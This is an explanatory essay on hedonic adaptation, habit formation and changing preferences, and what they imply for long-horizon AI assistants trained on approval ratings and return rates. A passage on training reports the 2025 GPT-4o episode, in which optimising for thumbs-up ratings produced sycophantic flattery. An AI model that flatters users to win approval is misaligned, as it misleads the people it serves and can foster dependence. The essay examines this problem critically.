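# Hedonic adaptation and what long-horizon AI assistants should optimise for

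## What a long-horizon assistant is and how its success is measured

A long-horizon assistant is an AI system that helps the same person repeatedly over months or years, often with memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way for many of its users, as do the apps that companies sell as AI companions. Much of what developers record to judge such a system is how well people liked a response and whether they came back. These measures are harder to interpret because the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances weakens with time, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation, and because what people use changes what they later want. An assistant tuned to keep one person satisfied therefore serves someone whose enjoyment and wishes both change, partly because of the assistant.

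### What memory changes

Without memory, an assistant can use only the current conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024 the model could save notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from many past chats without any request. The 2026 version also updates memories, so a planned visit to Singapore is recorded as a past one once its date has passed. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it. The company says it built the system for "multi-year time horizons".

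*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which introduces a test of long-term memory in AI agents, divides what an assistant might remember about a person into preferences, activities and goals. These can conflict. If someone prefers to talk until one in the morning but has a goal of sleeping more, an assistant that follows the preference works against the goal. OpenAI judges its own memory system by whether the model carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. These are sensible tests of memory, but a system could pass them all whether the user's life was getting better or worse.

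Repetition also matters. A single over-generous answer does little harm, since the person can dismiss it or ask somebody else. But over-generous answers across three hundred evenings can change whom the person confides in and what sort of answer they expect, and those changes then affect what they ask for next.

### How feedback becomes behaviour

Developers start with a model that can continue text and train it on examples of good responses. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce the responses that people are predicted to prefer. In its simplest form, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r. A common formula links the scores to the choices:

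P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts they will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. The assistant then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the assistant more likely to write the kinds of response that score highly. Developers usually add a penalty if the assistant drifts far from the starting model, because the scores are reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people compared.

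The score predicts a judgment that a rater makes within a minute or so of reading. It does not reflect whether the advice worked out a month later, unless the rater foresaw the outcome.

In practice, companies mix several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also rewards ChatGPT for correctness, safety and keeping to its published rules of behaviour, and the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. Approval is therefore only one of the signals used to train the assistant, and companies choose how much weight to give it.

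Selection continues after training, when engineers produce several candidate versions and run an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. OpenAI compares the candidates on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. In that month's test, users preferred one candidate's responses and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it felt off, but the company released it, then within days began to withdraw it because of its sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify.

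OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings to the training signals for that version, then used thumbs ratings to help decide whether it was good. If people tend to reward flattery, training any assistant this way will make it more flattering, and the change will then register as an improvement in testing. Staff who disliked the tone provided an independent check, but the company overrode it. The episode lasted only days, so we can learn from it how a version gets chosen, but very little about how a year of using that version would affect anyone.

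It is reasonable to track whether people return. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when users return, it shows that the product is useful enough to come back to, and people do abandon tools that fail them. The return rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Once developers use it to choose between versions, it also becomes an optimisation target, the measured quantity that they train or tune a system to increase. A proxy that was informative before developers optimised for it can become much less informative afterwards.

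The makers of recommender systems faced this problem earlier. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Typically it predicts how likely the user is to click on or watch each item, puts the likeliest at the top, and uses the response to improve the next prediction. An assistant composes its output rather than selecting existing items, but a developer can use people's responses to improve it in the same way. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, write that early recommenders pursued clicks, views and likes, and that platforms turned to "long-term value" after finding that these signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests. Most platforms then measured long-term value by retention (whether users keep coming back) or by sustained engagement (clicks, messages, time spent), so they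 were still measuring how much people used the product, but over a longer period.

### Three theories of wellbeing, and how to measure each

Whether an assistant leaves someone better or worse off depends on what "better off" means. Philosophers use "wellbeing" for how well a person's life goes for that person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families.

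Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The view goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*. Jeremy Bentham, one of its best-known modern defenders, held that the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and believed it was real. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Hedonism lends itself fairly well to measurement. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which recommends questions to national statistics offices, includes a diary in which people rate each episode of their day, as soon as possible afterwards, from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant).

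Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Economists adopted this view because choices seemed to reveal desires, whereas pleasure can't be observed directly. Training an assistant on users' choices relies on similar reasoning. For assistants, the most awkward case for the theory is Derek Parfit's example of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If every fulfilled desire adds to wellbeing, taking up the drug seems to make a person's life better. Some desire theorists respond by prioritising desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

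Life satisfaction is the common survey measure closest to desire theory. The OECD question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and people answer from 0 to 10. The question is meant to elicit a considered judgment rather than a report of current mood. The match with desire theory is loose, because a man who wrongly believes that his marriage is happy may answer 9 even though he wants a happy marriage and does not have one.

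On the third view, certain things are good for people even when they bring no extra pleasure and satisfy no existing desire. These "objective lists" often include knowledge and friendship, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means running one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Critics call the view elitist because it seems to let philosophers overrule people about what is good for them. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. Measuring success on this view means checking how people actually function. The framework in the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) covers health, knowledge and skills, safety and social connections, among other things. Researchers can also ask people whether they are able to do what they value, but the answers show only whether people feel able. An assistant that does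 the work for them might strengthen that feeling while their skill declines.

### One year of use, three verdicts

Suppose a woman in a troubled relationship talks to an assistant for an hour every night. She used to spend that hour worrying and would have rated it −2. The conversations are warm and she rates them +2, a gain of four points. But she now takes her complaints to the assistant and never to her partner, and her rating for each of the two hours she spends with him every evening slips from 0 to −1, a loss of two points. A hedonist who adds up the whole evening finds her two points better off, half the gain from the conversations alone. If she gets used to the comfort and her rating of the conversations fades to 0, the net gain disappears.

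A desire theorist has to decide which desires count. On some three hundred nights, the user wanted reassurance and got it. She also wanted all year to decide whether to stay, and in December she is no closer to deciding. A simple count of satisfied desires favours the year, but a theory that gives priority to desires about her life as a whole counts against it. Her life-satisfaction score might still rise from 5 to 6 because she feels understood.

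On an objective list theory of well-being, the year looks poor. She sees her friends less because she now confides in the assistant instead, and she knows no more than before about how her partner sees things. The verdicts would change if the assistant had helped her rehearse the difficult conversation and she had then held it. The year might then have included several evenings at −3 and ended with the relationship mended or properly over.

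Her thumbs-up ratings and nightly visits would have made the first year look like a success under any of these theories, and the second year might well have scored lower on both measures.

### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues, a group mostly at Google, have given this gap a name. By "alignment myopia" they mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences combined with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They divide wellbeing into four facets and set the early benefits of AI use against its possible costs over time:

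| Facet | What the user gains at once | What repeated use may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help across skill gaps | Weaker critical thinking, recall and expertise |
| Social health | Advice, company, relief from loneliness | Rustier social skills, less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Affective wellbeing | Comfort, fewer negative feelings | Emotional dependence, lower resilience |
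| Identity and agency | A place to explore and disclose, more confidence | Less trust in one's own judgment, a weaker sense of owning one's work |

The middle column lists what users can feel and rate immediately. The drawbacks emerge slowly, so a rating of a single response can hardly capture them. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first public account of the version it withdrew, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

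Denton and colleagues review other people's research and add no data of their own, and the evidence they cite varies in strength. Some of it is direct, such as a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. Other parts, especially on society at large, are warnings. They also report that AI companions can improve the long-term wellbeing of people who already have a moderate social network, and they say explicitly that training methods are not the only cause of the harms they list.

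The argument shows that short-term signals leave out a lot, but maximising them does not necessarily make people worse off, because a measure can omit something and still rise and fall with it. Reassurance, for example, might calm the woman enough to talk to her partner. Whether satisfaction and wellbeing diverge over months, for whom and by how much, is an empirical question.

It is also unclear what should replace the present signals. *Position*, a paper arguing for language models optimised for wellbeing, proposes measuring sustained progress towards goals and reduced regret. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that human flourishing takes too many forms to fit into any single reward signal. Denton and colleagues reject replacing immediate preferences with one fixed conception of the good, partly because doing so risks paternalism.

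### The question to be answered

Whether maximising a user's satisfaction over months leaves that user worse off depends on the comparison. Comparing the user with the same person a year earlier is easy but weak, since jobs, health and relationships change in a year with or without an assistant. Comparing users with similar people who had no assistant is better, and is useful to someone deciding whether to start using one. A developer is instead deciding what the assistant should optimise for, so the relevant comparison is with the same person over the same months, using an assistant tuned for engagement, approval ratings, what users endorse on reflection, or what they are able to do. The woman might be better off with her nightly reassurance than with an hour of worry, and still much worse off than with an assistant that had helped her start the conversation she was avoiding.

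## How enjoyment fades with repetition and time

A hedonist would say that the woman who talked to an assistant every night was clearly better off only while she still enjoyed the conversations. Two processes could reduce that enjoyment. Satiation is the decline in enjoyment from repeatedly consuming the same thing. It sets in within minutes or days, and enjoyment recovers after a break. Hedonic adaptation takes months or years and follows a lasting change, such as a new house or a lost job. It shifts the person's reference level, which is the standard they have come to expect. New experiences feel better or worse in comparison with that level.

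If the woman is tired of the conversations because she has had one every night, a week off should restore much of the pleasure. If she has instead come to regard a sympathetic listener at any hour as normal, a week off will feel like a loss, and getting the listener back will only return her to where she was. Her ratings would fall in both cases, so a developer who saw only the ratings could not tell which process caused the fall.

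### Satiation

People become satiated with songs, restaurants, toys and even new acquaintances, not just food. Even with food, fullness explains little of the effect. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, reviews evidence that liking for a food drops within a couple of minutes of eating it, long before digestion could matter. The size of the drop depends little on calories. Someone who has had enough of one food will salivate again as soon as a new one arrives, which is why people who are "full" still want dessert.

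In the standard experiment, participants taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they want to stop, and then rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. Liking also falls for foods that share the eaten food's flavour, texture or shape, so people seem to tire of particular features of an experience, usually the ones they are paying attention to. In one of Redden's experiments, everyone ate the same assortment of jellybeans, but some saw a label naming each flavour and others saw only the label "jellybean". Those who saw the flavour labels tired of the jellybeans more slowly.

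Satiation also depends on memory. People with amnesia show less of it, as do people who were distracted while eating. Researchers have increased satiation by speeding up an on-screen clock so that less time seemed to have passed since the last helping. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) sorts the causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and self-reflection. The clock experiment belongs with self-reflection because the clock changed only people's sense of how recently they had consumed the same thing.

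Variety slows satiation, but it also increases consumption. In one experiment that Redden cites, people ate over 40% more when a four-course meal offered varied foods. Enjoying each mouthful more is good for the diner, at least during the meal, but eating more may not be. An assistant that varied its tone and topics might likewise hold someone's interest longer without being more useful.

How long enjoyment takes to recover depends on what is repeated. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, so seven days was apparently enough. But after people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, their enjoyment of it had hardly recovered three weeks later. Some things, particularly unfamiliar ones, become more enjoyable with repetition. Participants who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less but ended up liking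 it more.

People also differ in whether and how quickly their enjoyment fades. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* describes three patterns: no decline, steady decline and a rapid early drop. An average over all three would show a gradual decline, which would poorly describe both the people who never tire of something and those who tire of it almost at once.

### What a break does

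If enjoyment recovers during a break, interrupting a pleasure should make it more enjoyable. *Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2015) describes an experiment by Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis in which people received a three-minute massage. Those who had a 20-second pause in the middle rated the massage more highly and would have paid more to repeat it.

Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, tested an interruption that almost nobody wants, television adverts. They showed an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* to 87 students who had no prior opinion of it, about half with the original adverts and the rest without. The students then compared *Taxi* with a similar sitcom, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 (definitely prefer *Happy Days*) to +5 (definitely prefer *Taxi*). Those who saw the adverts averaged +0.92, and those who didn't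 averaged −0.90. Another 74 students, who only read a description of one version and guessed how viewers would respond, got the direction wrong, with an average guess of −1.86 with adverts and +0.35 without.

To test whether the adverts helped only by being so dull that they made the sitcom look good, the researchers interrupted a cartoon with a commercial that people liked at least as much. The interruption still helped. They also showed two short nature documentaries either one after the other or in alternating halves, so that each interrupted the other. Viewers rated the alternating version 5.20 out of 9 and the continuous one 4.62.

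The best evidence about the mechanism comes from their last experiment, which used two Bollywood dance scenes. In a pretest, viewers had tired quickly of the first scene and hardly at all of the second. Adverts raised the first scene's average rating from 3.41 to 5.35 on a nine-point scale, but made no reliable difference to the second, which scored 5.15 with them and 5.38 without. In a separate experiment, younger viewers liked a clip more with an advert in the middle, whereas viewers over 35 tended to like it less. So a break seems to help when enjoyment is falling, but can make an experience worse when enjoyment is steady.

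The researchers say people avoid breaks that would help them partly because the show is more fun than the advert at every moment. Someone who always picks the better option for the next minute will never choose the advert, even if it would have made the whole half hour more enjoyable. A system that learns from such choices would learn to leave the breaks out.

Quoidbach and Dunn tested a much longer break. They invited students to the laboratory to eat a piece of chocolate, then randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first group to eat no chocolate, gave the second about two pounds of it and told them to eat as much as they comfortably could, and gave the third no instructions. A week later, the 55 students who returned ate another piece and rated their mood from 1 to 5. Those who had abstained averaged 3.07, against 2.56 for those with the large supply and 2.64 for those without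 instructions.

The group that abstained found the second tasting about as pleasant as the first, while mood after eating fell by more than a third of a point in the other two groups. The evidence for a drop was clear in the group with the large supply but only marginal in the third group. The third group ate chocolate on about three days and the well-supplied group on about six, yet their moods after the second tasting were almost the same. Perhaps eating somewhat less chocolate does little and only near-total abstinence helps, although a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

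Only 16 people completed the week without chocolate, and more people dropped out of that group than out of the others. Those who stayed may have had more self-control or found the week easy. The students who abstained also savoured the chocolate more, but the savouring score included how much they looked forward to eating it again. That item measures wanting (the drive to seek something out) as much as liking (the pleasure it gives). A week without chocolate could increase wanting without increasing liking, so the mood ratings are better evidence of pleasure.

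### The hedonic treadmill

The idea that people get used to lasting changes became influential through a 1971 essay by the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) explains that the essay compared emotion to smell. People soon stop noticing a constant odour, and Brickman and Campbell thought that emotions adjust to circumstances in much the same way. On this view, good and bad events move people only briefly before they return to neutral, so someone who pursues happiness is on a treadmill, running without getting anywhere.

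In a 1978 study, Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 people who had experienced neither. The winners were slightly happier than the comparison group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The accident victims were less happy, though not by as much as most people would expect. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on how events affect subjective wellbeing, traces how later accounts stated the result more strongly. An influential 1984 review reported that lottery winners were no happier than other people and quadriplegics no less happy.

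The data never supported that. When Diener and colleagues recalculated the difference between the accident victims and the comparison group, it was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The study also questioned each person only once, so nobody could compare the winners' and accident victims' happiness before and after the event to tell whether they had adapted. With only 22 winners, the study could also easily have missed a real but moderate gain.

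Later psychologists replaced the return to neutral with a return to a personal baseline, or set point. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes the classical version of this theory, in which heritable factors mainly determine the set point and lasting change is impossible. Diener and colleagues accepted that people have baselines but argued for several revisions. They placed most people's baseline above neutral, because pleasant emotions outweighed unpleasant ones in about three quarters of the samples they reviewed. They also argued that pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and life satisfaction can change separately, so a person may become more satisfied with life while feeling less joy.

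Baseline life satisfaction can also change. In a German study that followed people for 17 years, 24% reported significantly different life satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had changed by about two standard deviations or more. Most people stayed near their starting level, as set-point theory predicts.

### What people adapt to, and what they don't

Germany's study is a panel, in which researchers interview the same people every year. They can compare a person's satisfaction before and after a wedding or a redundancy, which was not possible in the 1978 study. However, researchers do not assign these events at random, and people often anticipate them.

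People come closest to full adaptation after a wedding. On average, Germans in the panel became more satisfied around the time they married and then drifted back to their earlier level. Individuals varied widely, though, with some staying well above their old baseline for years and others staying below it. The baseline is also doubtful, because many couples already lived together before marrying, so it included whatever satisfaction they had gained from having a partner. According to Replication Index, a later analysis of the German data found that single people became happier when they moved in with someone. They became even happier around the wedding, then fell back to the level they had reached while living together, which was still higher than when they were single. So people seem to get used to being newly married but not entirely to having a partner.

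Adaptation to bereavement is slow and incomplete. Widows and widowers in the German panel took about eight years to get almost back to their previous level of satisfaction.

Housing provides the best experimental evidence of partial adaptation. TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds simple houses for families who live in shacks of cardboard, tin and plastic. Each house has 18 square metres of raised floor and a rainproof roof, but no kitchen or bathroom. The charity could not afford a house for everybody, so it chose families by lottery. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) used the lottery as an experiment covering 2,373 households in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO built in two phases, so by the follow-up survey some families had been in their houses for about 16 months and others for about 24.

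After 16 months, the offer of a house had raised the share of households satisfied with their quality of life by roughly 20 percentage points compared with households that lost the draw. After 24 months, the gain had shrunk by some 60%, to about 8 points. Satisfaction with the floor, walls, roof and protection from rain also lost between 41% and 55% of its initial gain. It was still higher than in the comparison group, as was satisfaction with life.

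The 60% figure comes from comparing different families at one time rather than following the same families over time. A lottery decided which families within each settlement were offered a house, but it did not decide which settlements came first. The comparison is still reasonable because the two groups of settlements looked alike beforehand. The pattern was in the same direction in all three countries, but was statistically clear only in Mexico. In the journal version, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) extrapolated from a model to forecast that the whole gain would disappear after 28 months. Replication Index reports this forecast as an observed result, but the researchers had no survey at 28 months.

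People adapt much less to unemployment. Their life satisfaction drops when they lose a job and stays low for as long as they are out of work. A new job then feels no better than the old one had, even at first. Both findings contradict the treadmill theory, which predicts that people would adapt to unemployment and then get a temporary lift from finding work. Diener and colleagues thought that some of the damage persisted even after people found work. Replication Index reports that later studies with better controls did not confirm this lasting effect, and attributes most of the loss of satisfaction to lost income. This evidence suggests that people's satisfaction follows their current circumstances more closely than a comparison with last year.

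Disability can also lower life satisfaction for many years. A study of two national panels followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found very little adaptation. People officially certified as 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level. Many participants were older people whose health kept getting worse, so they had no stable condition to get used to. A younger person who loses a leg and has good rehabilitation may do much better. Feelings can recover even when life satisfaction does not. In one study of people with spinal cord injuries, happiness was their strongest emotion just two months after the accident.

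More recent evidence from lottery winners counts against the treadmill theory, although their supposed return to normal once did much to support it. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading over more than a decade. Winning a large prize had smaller effects on happiness and mental health. This is a much stronger test than the 1978 study because the sample was large and chance decided who won.

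Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler proposed that people get used to some things and not others because a circumstance affects them only as long as it draws their attention. An unpaid bill keeps reminding an unemployed man of his situation, whereas a family may stop noticing that the roof doesn't leak. The idea fits many of the results, but Diener and colleagues cautioned that nobody had tested it rigorously and that it could not explain all of them.

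Replication Index distinguishes fading excitement from rising aspirations. A phone that delights its owner in 2026 may give less pleasure in 2028 because its novelty has gone, or because it seems slow next to newer phones. These need different remedies, since a week without the phone might renew the pleasure of using it but wouldn't make it compare any better with a newer one. Close relationships seem to resist both processes, perhaps because they involve people in something that keeps changing. An assistant might fade into the background as a roof does, or keep people involved as a companion does, so studies of actual use are needed to find out which happens.

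### What adaptation may be for

The simplest explanation for why pleasure fades is that people pay attention mainly to changes, which may signal danger or opportunity, while a constant background rarely requires action. Redden adds that satiation would have led our ancestors to eat a wider range of nutrients and discouraged them from eating so much that they became slow and easy prey.

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offered a more precise argument in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treated happiness as a measuring instrument that guides choices. They assumed that feelings can only get so good or so bad, and that people cannot tell two feelings apart if the difference is too small.

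A hypothetical forager can choose among several patches of bushes, each yielding between 50 and 60 berries. Her feelings run from 0 to 10, and she cannot notice a difference smaller than one point. If that scale covers 0 to 1,000 berries, one point corresponds to 100 berries, and all the patches feel the same to her. If it covers only 50 to 60, each extra berry adds a noticeable point, and she can pick the best patch.

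Now she moves to a richer valley, where the patches yield between 150 and 160 berries. If her feelings stay tuned to the old range, every patch will feel like a perfect 10 and she again won't be able to choose well. Her feelings become useful again only when they shift to the new range, so that 155 berries feel the way 55 used to. In the model, feelings therefore work best when they keep adjusting to what the person can expect, judging from her own past and from what other people get. The forager feels no happier in the richer valley, though she eats almost three times as many berries.

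Computer simulations suggest a related advantage. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents usually learn from the reward that a task provides. For some of the simulated agents, the reward also depended on prior expectations and comparisons, so the same outcome counted for less once an agent expected it. These agents were less happy by the paper's measure, but they learned faster. An intuitive explanation is that an agent that stays content with a decent result has little reason to look for a better one.

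Some evidence suggests that human feelings work this way over short periods. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had people play a game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to the chance of getting it. To play well, people had to learn the chances. Their happiness from moment to moment depended on whether they won and how likely they had thought a win was, not on how the size of the reward compared with what they had expected.

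None of this shows that evolution produced adaptation for these reasons. A simulation can show that fading satisfaction would help a learner, but many useful traits never evolve. The game also lasted only minutes, so applying its results to a family's feelings about a house after two years is a large extrapolation. Still, if these explanations are even roughly right, people's feelings are a better guide to what to do next than to how well off they are.

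### Can people benefit from something they no longer enjoy?

Suppose a man rates his happiness at 7 out of 10 before a chronic illness and at 7 again two years after it began. We can conclude from these ratings that the illness has done him no lasting harm only if a 7 stands for the same feeling both times and feelings are all that matters to how well his life is going.

The first assumption may fail because people can change how they use a rating scale, which researchers call scale recalibration. Before his illness, the man may have thought of 10 as the best day he ever spent in the mountains. Now that he can't climb, a 10 may mean a day without pain. If he grades an ordinary day against this lower standard, he can give it a 7 even though he feels worse than he used to. Recalibration can also hide an improvement. A family that has moved out of a shack may now expect more of a home, and may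 call itself "fairly satisfied" in both places even though it feels much better in the second.

Researchers can reduce this problem in a short experiment. Nelson and colleagues worried that viewers who had just seen dull adverts might rate *Taxi* more generously only because they were comparing it with the adverts. So for their main question, they asked viewers to compare *Taxi* with *Happy Days*, which gave everyone the same standard. They also asked how much viewers would pay for a set of episodes. A fixed standard is much harder to find over several years, since people's views of the other show and of the money may change too. Researchers can ask people to rate their earlier feelings again by today's standards, but this relies on memory.

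If people's standards follow their circumstances, their ratings will understate both losses and gains. This recalibration cannot easily explain the large, lasting drop in satisfaction after disability, because it should have made the drop look smaller. A return to the old level is easier to doubt, since it might reflect a real recovery, a changed scale or some of each. Standards do not adjust completely, however. Diener and colleagues point out that people in wealthy countries with secure human rights consistently report higher wellbeing, which they would not do if either their feelings or their use of the scale had fully adjusted.

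A change of scale also differs from a change of goals. Replication Index discusses a study in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with life than people who had become disabled later, no matter how long ago. This may be because the first group formed their idea of a good life with the disability already part of it, while the second group had to revise theirs. Suppose the man who loved climbing comes to care deeply about painting instead, and paints every day. A desire theorist can count this as a real recovery, because the man again has what he wants. On an objective list theory, he may still be worse off for having lost his mobility, even if painting makes up for some of it.

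*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) challenges the second assumption. Loewenstein and Ubel wanted a standard for judging policies that steer people away from common mistakes. People's own choices can't provide it, because using them would assume that whatever people choose makes them better off, which is what is in doubt. Measuring happiness avoids that assumption, but people with serious chronic conditions often adapt and report high levels of happiness while still placing great value on being healthy. A health service that went by happiness ratings alone would have little reason to cure them. Loewenstein and Ubel take this to show that wellbeing includes things that ratings of feelings leave out, such as meaning and the ability to do things. Amartya Sen made a related argument about people who have adapted to deprivation.

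Patients who long for a cure may overestimate how much happier it would make them, and might be no happier a year after getting it. People often misjudge how a change will make them feel, and healthy people consistently overestimate how unhappy disabled people are. This is a good objection if a patient wants to be healthy in order to feel better. It is much weaker if a woman on dialysis wants working kidneys so that she can travel to see her grandchildren. She could be right that a cure would let her travel even if, after a year of travelling, she rated her happiness the same as she does now.

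People who have recovered from an illness can provide useful evidence because they have lived both with it and without it. If they would still give up a lot to avoid falling ill again, it is harder to explain the value people place on health as a failure to imagine what illness is like. But even they may misremember how they felt, so their answers wouldn't settle the dispute between those who think only feelings matter and those who don't.

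A user may still benefit from an assistant after they stop feeling any particular pleasure in it, just as a family stays dry under a roof it no longer notices. Taking the assistant away and seeing how much the user minds would not prove that they were benefiting, because someone whose reference level has risen will experience the removal as a loss even if they were just as well off before they started using it.

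## How use changes what people want

Someone who would mind losing an assistant may have got used to having it, but months of use may also have made them want it more than they did at first, or want different things from it. People's preferences depend on what they have encountered, including the system that serves those preferences. This is called preference endogeneity, and it complicates any plan to give users what they want.

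Using something repeatedly can build a habit, make it more likeable through familiarity, or strengthen the urge for it without adding any pleasure. A log of messages sent to an assistant could look much the same in each case, although the person may gain a lot from the extra use or nothing at all.

### Habit and the stock of past use

Economists say that a good is habit-forming if using it today increases the demand for it tomorrow. Their best-known account is the one that Becker and Murphy (1988) set out in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. A 2015 outline of a later paper, *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction*, gives the central formula:

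U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)]

Here U is the person's utility at time t, c is current use of the addictive good, S is a stock built up by past use, and y is everything else the person consumes. A larger stock makes another unit of the good worth more.

In a simple version, tomorrow's stock is a fraction ρ of the sum of today's stock and today's use. If ρ is one half and a person uses an app for an hour a day, the stock rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and levels off at 1. If they stop, it halves every day. The stock can also lower utility directly. A smoker may feel worse because of years of smoking but still get more from the next cigarette than a beginner would.

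The model assumes a great deal of foresight. In *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), a reposted interview, Murphy describes a perfectly rational person who realises that smoking today will raise his demand for cigarettes later, and who takes this into account before lighting the first one. Becker and Murphy call people rational if they follow a consistent plan to maximise their utility over time. In their model, a small departure from such a person's usual level of use can still lead to heavy addiction or abstention if past use strongly affects current use. Stopping abruptly may then be the best way to end an addiction.

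If people do plan this well, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm done to others, not to protect people from their own habits. A developer could likewise argue that growing use of an assistant needs no correction. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* tests the assumption with cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet collected. Smokers cut down before the price rose, which suggests some foresight, although the paper also shows that earlier evidence for the model was fragile. But a smoker can foresee a tax and still smoke more than he meant to. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the model does not fit the many addicts who are ambivalent and want help controlling themselves.

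### An experiment on phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit formation and self-control problems separately. It defines a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen in advance. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

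To measure habit, they offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus for using these apps less during one three-week period. The bonus was $50 for each hour a person cut from their average daily use, up to a maximum of $150. This equals $2.50 for every hour avoided. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. A habit would produce this pattern, because it weakens during a spell of lower use and takes time to build up again.

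The researchers also tested foresight by announcing the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who plans as Becker and Murphy assume would start cutting down at once, since a weaker habit makes the bonus easier to earn. Participants cut only about 5 minutes a day, mostly right after the announcement. According to the researchers' model, this was 12% of the response that full foresight would have produced. Yet the same people predicted quite accurately that the bonus would go on reducing their use after it ended.

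To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day. Some people could override them, usually after a delay, and others could not. Nobody was paid to use the tool, but 89% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. Over twelve weeks, use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and it was still down by 19 minutes a day in the last week. Roughly half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they always did what they had planned.

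The study estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. The researchers observed a 22-minute reduction from the limits, then used their model to estimate how much further use would fall as habits weakened. The result therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimate larger.

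In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief with almost the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) emphasise how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness and life satisfaction did not clearly change. Allcott et al. also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it, and that a habit may reflect learning or investment that benefits them. Harm is more likely when a habit combines with a self-control problem, because each day's overuse then increases the next day's.

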